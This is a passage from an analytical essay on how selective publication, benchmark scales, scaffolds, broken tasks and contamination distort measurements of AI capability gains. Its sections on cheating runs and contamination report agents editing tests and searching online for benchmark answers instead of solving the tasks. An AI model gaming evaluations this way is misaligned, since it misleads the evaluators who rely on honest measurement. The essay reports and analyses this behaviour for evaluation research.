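Suppose the project succeeds and the developer announces it. A reader who thought beforehand that more attempts and a better system were equally likely explanations should now favour the better system by only 51 to 49, so the announcement is almost no evidence for either one over the other.

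Hearing about every success wouldn't help much either, since the expected number is 2 in both cases. When p is small, the chance of at least one success is close to 1 − e^(−kp), which depends only on the product of k and p. A reader can roughly estimate that product from published successes, but needs to know k to work out p.

People may announce successes more often just because they make more attempts. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the number of attempts doubles every month, from 10 to 20, 40, 80 and 160, the chance of having at least one success to announce each month rises from 18% to 33%, 55%, 80% and 96%. An observer who plotted the announcements would see what looked like rapid progress, even though the system had not changed.

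Selective publication can also help sceptics. If a system makes an absurd mistake on 2% of prompts, a sceptic who tries 100 prompts has an 87% chance of finding at least one such mistake to publish.

Knowing that there was only one attempt doesn't settle the success rate either. The exact 95% interval for one success in one attempt runs from 2.5% to 100%. (The 5% mentioned earlier is the lower end of a one-sided interval.) Both intervals assume that the developer planned only one attempt. If it had planned 50 and one succeeded, the two-sided interval would run from 0.05% to about 11%.

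### 700 Erdős problems

A few groups have published every attempt, which shows how much a selective report could have left out. In the Erdős search mentioned earlier, for example, Feng and colleagues ran an agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open in early December 2025. Most of the team were at Google DeepMind or working with it. Aletheia is built on Gemini and checks its own answers before returning them.

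| Stage | Problems | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Tried | 700 | 100% |
| Answer passed Aletheia's own check | 212 | 30% |
| Clear enough for people to grade | 200 | 29% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9% |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new, in whole or in part | 5 | 0.7% |

A press office could have written a truthful headline from any of the last three rows. The largest drop among the correct answers, from 63 to 13, came from excluding answers to problems that were much easier than Erdős intended when their wording was taken literally or misread. Of the 13, Aletheia identified existing solutions in the literature for five, and people found earlier solutions to three more after Aletheia had produced its own. The other five were new, but three of them answer only part of a problem.

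Feng and colleagues report that, in their experts' opinion, none of the five solutions would make a research paper by itself, and some are at the level of exercises for graduate students. They tentatively describe one, the solution to problem 1051, as an early example of an AI system solving a slightly non-trivial problem on its own. They conclude that the problems had stayed open "through obscurity rather than difficulty".

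If many problems on a list are easy but forgotten, the first group to search the whole list will find a cluster of solutions, and the timing of that cluster will depend on when the group searches. This makes it harder to tell whether the cluster reflects a change in capability, because an older system might have found some of the same solutions if anyone had run it on all 700 problems.

The count of new results fell from nine to five as the team and outside experts found earlier solutions. Searching the literature took longer than checking the mathematics, and a team in a hurry for credit would have announced all nine. Other people also independently obtained five of the 13 results before the paper came out. Nobody graded the 488 answers that Aletheia's own check had rejected, so Aletheia may have solved a few more problems than the table shows.

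### 68 problems at a fixed price

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". Their benchmark supplies the denominator, a set of 68 conjectures that Bloom picked from the 652 problems still open on his site in August 2026. He chose those he considered hardest and most interesting. A person who solved any of them could expect to publish the solution in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with no human help and a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof or disproof that Lean accepts.

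A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch then ran Astra again on most of the conjectures, often with larger budgets and different set-ups. These runs fall outside the benchmark's rules, but Epoch published their results too.

| Problem | Outcome | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
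|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | Unsolved | 0 of 172 | |

If Epoch had been free to choose what to publish, it could truthfully have announced that Astra had solved five of Erdős's hardest open problems, including one from 1931, and that one solution had cost $47. But all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or more than $44,000 per solved problem. The benchmark run cost about $20,000 and solved two problems.

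Small decisions about what to count also matter when there are so few successes. Astra's prices weren't public at the time, so Epoch metered its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. As a result, attempts that hit the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. Epoch later recalculated the costs and removed problem 1, which Astra had solved in that run for $405, reducing its score from three to two.

The repeated attempts also show that a single success rate for all problems would describe the results poorly. If Astra had a 3% chance of solving any conjecture on each attempt, three attempts at each would solve about six of the 68, which is close to the actual five. But those successes would be scattered across the problems, whereas Astra solved two problems every time and 56 never. For those 56, the average success rate is probably below 2%. Somebody looking for a success to publish would therefore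 have had a better chance by choosing a problem that was easier for Astra than by retrying one of the 56.

The scores alone are weak evidence of how much better Astra is than the other models. If Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally good and two of their 136 attempts happened to succeed, both successes would be Astra's about a quarter of the time. The repeats are more informative. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten attempts, always for less than $300, while each of the other four models failed on both. This is unlikely to be luck, so Astra is probably better on these two problems.

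The zeros understate what the older models could do, though, because Bloom had to choose problems that were still open. All 68 were still unsolved after people had spent many months trying AI models on his list. If GPT-5.5 could easily solve a problem and somebody had asked it to, that problem was no longer available, so the benchmark leaves out some of the older models' best results. Bloom roughly estimates that AI had already solved three to five Erdős problems of this standard before the benchmark existed.

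Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, listed 17 solved problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from the large set of proofs that OpenAI released that month. This total isn't comparable with the count of two from eight weeks earlier, because it includes Epoch's extra attempts and solutions from anyone, at any cost. Epoch lists outside solutions separately and doesn't count them toward any model's score. A stronger model may well be part of the reason for the apparent sudden gain.

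The choice of problems can affect a reported success rate more than the choice of model. Tao cites the second round of First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute research problems they have solved but not published. Seven of its ten problems received a passing solution from at least one of four AI systems, all using models available by late May 2026. Astra came out months later and solved 3% of Bloom's list. First Proof's figure combines the successes of four systems and doesn't require proofs in Lean, but much of the gap must come from the problems themselves. A company that could choose between the two lists after seeing the results could report either 70% or 3%.

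### Keeping the best result

A developer can also make many attempts and publish only the one that scored best. Peer review makes this easy because rejections are private. As Kirgis and colleagues point out, a developer can submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances. If reviewers accept 10% of a system's papers, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance.

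AI Scientist-v2 is a system that writes research papers. Its developers disclosed that they had submitted three of them to a workshop at a machine-learning conference in 2025. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. One success in three gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.8% to 91% for the success rate, and that rate covers only submitted papers. To learn how often the system writes an acceptable paper, a reader would also need to know how many papers it wrote and how the developers chose these three.

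*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of keeping the best result on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers and the votes determine each model's score. The paper found that some companies had tested many private versions of a model there before releasing one. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025.

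Each score is partly luck, because it depends on who happened to vote and on what. The version with the highest score is probably both better and luckier than average. Singh and colleagues tested the effect of luck by entering two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

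Arena, the organisation that runs the site, replied that the two copies' error margins overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company can benefit from noise alone by picking the highest score. The margins of about 21 points imply a standard deviation of about 11. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical models would score about 21 points too high on average. Arena's own estimate is lower, about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also objected, fairly, that much larger figures in the paper came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread.

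Arena's more important point is that an inflated score drifts back towards the true one after release, because new users keep voting and their votes are unaffected by the luck that got the model chosen. If the chosen version really is better, the improvement lasts, and Arena thinks it is good to help companies find their best model. If a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, Arena planned to label the model's score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address companies that choose the best of dozens of versions and leave the other scores unpublished.

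A lucky score on Chatbot Arena fades over the following weeks, but case reports have no such correction. After Lin showed his browser working, nobody ran the same agents on the same project again to see whether they would get as far. If his run was lucky, the record still shows it as it was first reported.

Selective publication can create a false gain when a company chooses from more versions than it did before. If a company tested one version of last year's model and published the best of 27 versions of this year's, its initial score would rise by about 20 points even if the two models were equally good.

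### When selection hides progress

So far, selection has made AI systems look better than they are, but it can also make them look worse. METR (2026) found this when it tried to measure how much AI tools speed up experienced developers. In an experiment in early 2025, developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR began a second experiment that August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for.

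By then, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to take part in METR's study. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. Another didn't finish any of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI.

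In the raw results, ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because the missing tasks and people are the ones AI helps most. METR had cut hourly pay from $150 to $50, which may be partly why they are missing. It calls the data very weak evidence for the size of any speedup.

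This kind of selection could even reverse the measured trend. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 60% on the other half, so the average saving is 35%. If the developer keeps half of the tasks with the larger saving out of the experiment, it measures 27%. A year later, a better system raises the larger saving from 60% to 80%, and the developer keeps all of the tasks in that half out. The true average has risen to 45%, but the experiment measures 10%. METR expects the problem to grow as AI improves.

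Other successes go unrecorded because nobody thinks to mention them. Gusev and Bernal Neira believe many researchers already use AI agents, mostly quietly. A company may also keep a result, or a whole model, to itself for months. When the news comes out, capabilities that built up gradually seem to arrive on one day. A chart of results by publication date would show a large jump on the day OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, even if the model had produced them at a steady rate.

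Published failures can mislead as well. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents six days and $3,000 in model fees for each of two research questions. Experts rejected both papers, but the team published the results anyway, which few developers would have done. Still, two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, whether they succeed or fail. If the true rate were 50%, both papers would still fail a quarter of the time.

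### What one success proves

Defenders of case reports can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that the first time an AI system does something, it proves that the thing is possible, however many failures went unpublished. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) says that recent AI results in mathematics "function as an existence proof". Kapoor and colleagues rely on similar reasoning when they recommend large one-off tests as early warnings. Someone preparing for AI agents that can break into computer networks gains little from learning that the first success took 50 attempts.

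A low success rate may also be good enough when checking takes little effort. At $300 per attempt and a success rate of 3%, a solution to one of Bloom's problems costs about $10,000, which Adamczewski and Bloom suggest is modest for an important result. Lean identifies the successful attempt automatically, so the failures cost money but take little of anyone's time. When software has no reliable test, somebody has to examine each attempt, so a 3% success rate may be useless.

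A success shows that a new system can do a task, but not that an older system couldn't. No number of failures can show that the older system's success rate is exactly zero. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2% takes 149 independent attempts without a success. Usually there is no record of failures, only an absence of reports, which may mean that nobody tried.

An episode from August 2026 shows how misleading that absence can be. OpenAI announced that Astra, then unreleased, had solved ten major open problems, including proving the existence of a nonsofic group, a kind of infinite algebraic structure. Soon afterwards, people got GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to prove the same result in ordinary chat windows, according to a comment quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Thezvi's explanation is that the main obstacle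 is often asking the right question. The older models had some help, because people now knew the problem was within reach, and a chat model with web access might have found the published proof. Still, at least part of Astra's apparent advantage may have come from OpenAI asking the question first.

An AI system's first success at a task is much stronger evidence of a real change when many people have already tried the task with older systems. Bloom singles out a few Erdős problems that AI solved in 2026, including the unit distance conjecture. These problems were famous in their fields and the subject of many papers, so hobbyists and companies had probably tried earlier models on them many times. Solving them is therefore fair evidence that something changed, though the change could be a much larger budget. Solving an obscure problem that nobody had given to a model before offers no such evidence.

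Gusev and Bernal Neira also argue that a limit measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date, while a measured capability doesn't go out of date in the same way, because later models add to it. This is mostly right as a guide to what AI can do. It is a mistake to cite a failure from 2024 as evidence of what systems can't do today, but successes from 2024 rarely need withdrawing.

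Checking can still overturn a claimed capability, as it did for four of Aletheia's nine new results. Later models can also lose abilities that earlier ones had. Epoch plans for this on its Erdős benchmark, where a later model's failure on a problem that an earlier one solved would suggest that the later model is weaker at mathematics. A published success rate can become too high or too low, because it depends on the budget and the choice of tasks as well as the model.

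Reports of older models' failures are more valuable for measuring change than reports of successes, because they are the only source for the older models' success rate, p_old. If researchers discard these failures as out of date, or never publish them, every later success will look sudden. Gusev and Bernal Neira ask people to report failures with the model and the date, and to repeat the experiment when new models arrive. In 2027, for example, researchers could measure the progress of research agents by giving a new agent the same six days and $3,000, with an equally difficult unpublished question, and comparing its paper with the two that experts rejected in 2026.

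## How do benchmarks measure a sudden gain, and what makes them misread it?

Benchmarks provide results from older models, which case reports usually lack. An evaluator can extend the trend in those results to the present and see how far above it a new model scores. The measured gain depends on the scale used and on how the evaluator tests for a jump. Faults in the benchmark can also create a false gain or hide a real one.

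A percentage score is a poor scale for measuring sudden gains because it stops at 100. Models now approach the maximum score on many benchmarks so quickly that a trend spanning several years has to be tracked across different sets of tasks. METR's time horizon and the ECI both allow this, in different ways.

### From task results to a time horizon

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. The professionals don't know the code beforehand, so an hour on this scale is an hour of work by a capable newcomer. Each agent attempts each task several times, and METR counts every run as a success or a failure.

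Kwa and colleagues fit a curve to those results. If t is the length of a task and h is the agent's time horizon, the predicted chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

This is a logistic curve, an S-shape between 0 and 1, in the logarithm of task length. β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer, but p is one half when t equals h, whatever the value of β. A program searches for the h and β that best match the agent's successes and failures.

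For an invented agent with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86, the formula predicts:

| Task length | 24 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 80% | 64% | 50% | 36% | 20% |

The agent's 80% horizon is therefore 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

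The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that differ a lot. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which then had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. A straight line on that plot means a constant doubling time. The fitted doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

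They trust this slope more than any one model's horizon. If METR's two-hour tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the slope hardly changes. A later reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports them. It allowed for errors in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, that bias could change the doubling time too, but this remains untested.

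A constant doubling time also needn't mean constant progress. Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. In METR's figures, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025. Models passed through the easier range during those two years, so some of the speed-up that researchers date to 2024 may result from the scale rather than from faster progress.

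### One scale from many benchmarks

The ECI needs no human times. It treats each benchmark score as the result of the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D and the benchmark's slope a, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Epoch AI estimates all of these numbers together from a large table of results. A model gets a high C if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark gets a high D if capable models do badly on it. C and D depend on each other, but the method works as long as enough models have been tested on more than one benchmark. The formula doesn't determine the units, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

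Here are the scores that the formula predicts for two invented benchmarks, both with a slope of 0.2.

| Model's capability | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmark (D = 120) | 88.1% | 98.2% | 99.8% | 99.97% |
| Hard benchmark (D = 150) | 1.8% | 11.9% | 50% | 88.1% |

Moving from 150 to 160 raises the score on the hard benchmark by 38 percentage points and barely changes the score on the easy one. An evaluator with only the easy benchmark would report that progress had stopped.

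Saturated benchmarks can also create false gains. One percentage point corresponds to 0.2 points of capability near a score of 50%, but 3.5 points between 98% and 99%. If the easy benchmark has 100 questions, one lucky guess near the top raises the capability estimate by as much as about three months of progress at the pace Epoch has measured since 2024. The index reduces this problem by combining many benchmarks, though only those that are still hard for the newest models provide much information about those models.

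The essay *General capability* objects that the ECI's intervals come from modelling assumptions, as with IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't really the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. This matters little for ranking models but a great deal for claims about speed, which compare the points gained in one year with the points gained in another.

### Three tests for a jump

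Suppose a developer's models score 100, 105, 110 and 115 at months 0, 4, 8 and 12. At month 14, a new model scores 123.

The older models gain 1.25 points a month, so the trend line reaches 117.5 at month 14. The new model scores 123, which is 5.5 points above the line. Dividing 5.5 by 1.25 shows that the trend would have taken another 4.4 months to reach that score. Converting gains into time lets an evaluator compare them across scales with different units. On METR's scale, a model with twice the predicted horizon is one doubling time ahead.

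The slope ratio compares rates instead. Measured between endpoints, it depends heavily on where the evaluator puts the break.

| Break at | Rate before | Rate after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 8 | 10/8 = 1.25 | 13/6 = 2.17 | 1.7 |
| Month 12 | 15/12 = 1.25 | 8/2 = 4 | 3.2 |

Both ratios are calculated from the same five scores. A writer who wanted a dramatic number would choose month 12, where the new rate is based on two models released two months apart.

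Measurement error makes the problem worse. If every score has an independent standard error of 2 points, about what Epoch's interval for Gemini 3 Pro (151.5 to 158.4) implies, the trend line's prediction for month 14 is also uncertain. The new model's distance of 5.5 points above trend then has a standard error of 2.9 points, which makes it 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold. The slope ratio of 3.2 could be anywhere from about 1 to 5.4, even if the old rate is exactly right.

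Now suppose a sixth model arrives at month 18.

| What happened at month 14 | Expected score at month 18 |
|---|---|
| A lucky measurement | 122.5 |
| A one-off step of 5.5 points | 128 |
| A new slope that began at month 8 | 131.7 |
| A new slope that began at month 12 | 139 |

A score near 128 would favour the step, and a score near 139 would favour the steep new slope. The gentler slope would give a score of 131.7, which is less than two standard errors from 128, so an evaluator would have to wait for a seventh model to tell it from a step.

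The slope ratio also changes with the scale. If horizons at equal intervals are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, the ratio at the midpoint is 1 on a logarithmic scale. On a linear scale, the slope rises from 1.5 to 6 hours per interval, so the ratio is 4. Both are correct, and people who disagree about whether AI progress is accelerating are sometimes looking at the same data on different axes.

### Has progress sped up since 2024?

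Epoch AI found that the best score on the ECI rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, an acceleration of roughly 90%. It found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024.

The rate before the break is the weak part of this comparison. In Epoch AI's table, the interval for the original GPT-4 runs from 115 to 133, which is more than two years of progress at the old pace. The rate also depends on the starting date. If we compare only the first and last scores, the best score rose by 7.9 points a year from December 2021 to April 2024, but by 4.2 a year if we start with GPT-3.5 in March 2022. From April 2024 to November 2025, it rose by 16.6 a year, so progress after the break was about two or about four times as fast, depending on the starting date. Epoch fits lines to all the leading models, which is more reliable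 than comparing endpoints, and it advises caution about values from before 2023.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a more demanding test. It fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, to four measures of capability. It then judged each curve by how well it predicted later results that the fitting hadn't used, mainly those of the following six months, which is a good protection against curves that fit the past too closely. Epoch also repeated the analysis with scores filled in for the days between releases, because a company's progress can look faster when it releases models more often.

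On three measures (the ECI, METR's horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks), two separate lines gave the best predictions, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several smooth curves did almost as well, so Epoch AI doesn't commit to a precise rate. Its earlier method assumed a single breakpoint, and Epoch acknowledges that real accelerations might be more gradual.

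The fourth measure, an index built from the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't been training for. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could easily miss a change. Even so, if a gain appears only where developers have concentrated their training, a chart line labelled "capability" overstates how broad the gain is.

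The doubling time of METR's horizon depends on the period and the tasks. METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January and published doubling times in days for both versions, with 95% intervals where it had them.

| Models released | 170 tasks | 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 197 |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

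Both columns show faster growth in recent years. But changing the tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, even though the models were mostly the same. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times that of GPT-4's November 2023 version on the old suite and 59 times on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and that the new suite is better overall. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, so the exact values have since changed.

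It is harder to say whether progress sped up again in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, compared Anthropic's models from before and after October 2025 on the company's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices of analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When every developer's models were included, the ratio was 1.4. METR suggests that this figure may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

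This dispute is a real example of the worked series. The results for Anthropic's released models alone also fit a one-off step at Claude Mythos Preview, with the old slope before and after it. thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that newer models rule this out. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three internal models that finished training between July and October 2026. Including them raised the ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. Results from newer models are the right kind of evidence, but this rise is small compared with the interval, and nobody outside Anthropic can test the internal models independently. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk.

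Measures of the whole industry show less change. Epoch AI describes the best ECI score as rising in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian technology site's report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Taken at face value, the second rate is 1.2 times the first, though the two figures come from different versions of the index and cover overlapping periods. Several measures provide good support for the acceleration in 2024. A second acceleration since late 2025 is plausible for Anthropic and may be much weaker, or absent, for AI as a whole.

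### Too few long tasks

Only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, and METR warns that the suite's measurements above that length are unreliable.

Six runs of each of those five tasks yield 30 results, but most agents either always or never succeed at a given task, so the effective sample size is closer to five. An agent that completes three of the five could have a true success rate on such tasks of anywhere from 15% to 95%. The fitted curve still produces a horizon, mostly by extrapolating from shorter tasks.

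The human times are also less reliable for the longest tasks. METR had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks that run eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Even below the 16-hour limit, the uncertainty is large. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729. That interval spans just over two doublings, or about nine months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. A model could be four months ahead of trend without METR being able to detect it.

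METR has since added much longer tasks. Its November update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models remain weaker on tasks that require judgement than on coding. The longer tasks raise the limit of what the suite can measure, but METR has only estimates of how long people would need to complete them.

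### What to do with runs in which the model cheats

Some agents engage in reward hacking, for example by editing the test. METR uses language models, keyword searches and human readers to look for such runs, and several reviewers decide how to score them.

An evaluator can count a cheating run as a failure, leave it out, or count it as a success, and the estimated time horizon rises in that order. The choice makes little difference for most models, but METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, respectively.

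At a doubling time of 131 days, going from 11.3 to 71 hours takes about 11 months of progress, and going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes about 20. Either gain is larger than most claimed jumps. The range is so wide partly because cheating on a few long tasks affects the estimate at task lengths where the suite has little other evidence.

Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's capability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Leaving those runs out overstates capability if the model cheats mainly on tasks it can't do. So a change in how often models cheat can look like a change in capability, and an evaluator who publishes one number has to choose between risking an underestimate and risking an overestimate.

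### The same model in different software

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, tested GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds and published both results on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold, which is the same for every developer's model, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

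A professional player of these games would want the second scaffold. But anyone who compares Astra's 99.9% in that scaffold with an older model's score in the standard one credits Astra with 37 points that came from the scaffold.

The choice of scaffold can also change which model looks better. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* tested several models on a coding benchmark with one plain scaffold that only lets the model type commands. (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation.)

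| Model | Score its developer reported | Score in the plain scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | 56.7% |

GPT-5.4 leads Opus 4.6 by four points in the developers' figures but trails it by six in the plain scaffold. OpenAI's models scored higher in Codex, the company's own agent software, but the gains varied widely. The smallest version of GPT-5.4 gained 15 points, while the full version gained only four. An evaluator therefore can't correct for a scaffold's effect by subtracting a fixed amount.

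Comparisons of models under the same conditions used to be rare. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, looked at earlier results on nine agent benchmarks and found that only two had results for four or more of the models in question with the same scaffold. When METR changed its testing software, it ran five models in both versions on the same tasks. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in the old version, but METR attributes most of the changes in its estimates to the new tasks and to chance.

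### Broken tasks

SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark that CAIS used, contains 731 public tasks from real software projects. The model reads a description of a feature or a bug, changes the code, and passes if hidden tests succeed. OpenAI had recommended it as a replacement for an older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, after finding design faults and contamination in the older one. The best models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

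OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then audited the replacement. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Agents examined these more closely, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken. Experienced engineers, with five reviewing each task, counted 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation of it.

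Some tests reject correct solutions because they require details that the task description never mentions. Others are too weak and pass incomplete work. These two faults distort a trend in opposite directions. If the tests for 30% of tasks reject every honest answer, a model that improves from 40% to 80% on the sound tasks rises only from 28% to 56% on the benchmark, and a perfect model stops at 70%, which an observer would see as a plateau.

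Yet the best score was 80.3%, or 587 tasks. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks are sound, so at least 105 of the passes were on broken tasks. Weak tests explain some of these, but the engineers named them as the main problem in only about 69 tasks, which leaves at least 36 passes on tasks with some other main fault. The models may have guessed the unstated requirements from the style of the surrounding code, which is a real skill, or they may have already known the answer.

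### Answers in the data and training for the test

SWE-Bench Pro takes its tasks from public projects, so the correct solution to a task is often online. CAIS found that agents could read it in the project's saved history or download the corrected code. CAIS hid the history and blocked the relevant websites, but warns that more capable models may find other ways to get the solutions. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* runs, some agents searched Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data, for the benchmark's answers instead of solving the task.

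Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's answers in a model's training data, is harder to detect because it doesn't show in the log. It can also change the measured rate of progress. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified and found a doubling time of about 70 days, half the 143 days they measured for 2024 models on their own tasks. They suggested that the people who estimated task lengths for that benchmark had underestimated how long the easier tasks take. OpenAI's later finding of contamination is another possible explanation, since newer models have had more opportunity to see the answers, but nobody has measured how much each contributed.

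Developers can also improve a score honestly, by training a model on tasks similar to the benchmark's. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success, works best on tasks whose answers a program can check, and most benchmarks consist of such tasks. The resulting gain is real, but a benchmark can't show how far it extends to other work.

One check is to measure success on work that nobody designed as a test. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates how often agents complete OpenAI researchers' own tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

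METR's formula converts these rates into rough horizons if each group of tasks is placed at the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of five months. That is close to METR's pace, although the horizons are far shorter than those METR reports for recent models. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16 because the curve became flatter.

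These estimates extrapolate well beyond the data, which contain no tasks under two hours, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents. But the estimates help explain a disagreement over how well benchmarks track progress on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's data that benchmarks overstate this progress and that the gap is growing. The claim that the gap is growing relies on the 80% success level. At 50%, the same data look much more like METR's trend. People who need an agent to work nearly every time have therefore seen less improvement this year than people who can discard half the attempts.

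### Budgets that hide ability

Every benchmark run has a limit on time or money. If the limit is too low, the score measures only what the model can do on a small budget, and a new model that makes better use of a large budget scores no better than its predecessor. On the Erdős benchmark, for example, three of the five conjectures that Astra eventually solved cost more than the $300 limit.

Ordinary benchmarks have far smaller budgets. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* runs cost about $40,000 for 21,730 attempts, or less than $2 each. By October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth were using at least $23,000 worth. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a researcher's day covers many tasks. Still, benchmarks that spend a dollar or two per task provide little evidence of how much agents have improved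 at the long projects that case reports describe.

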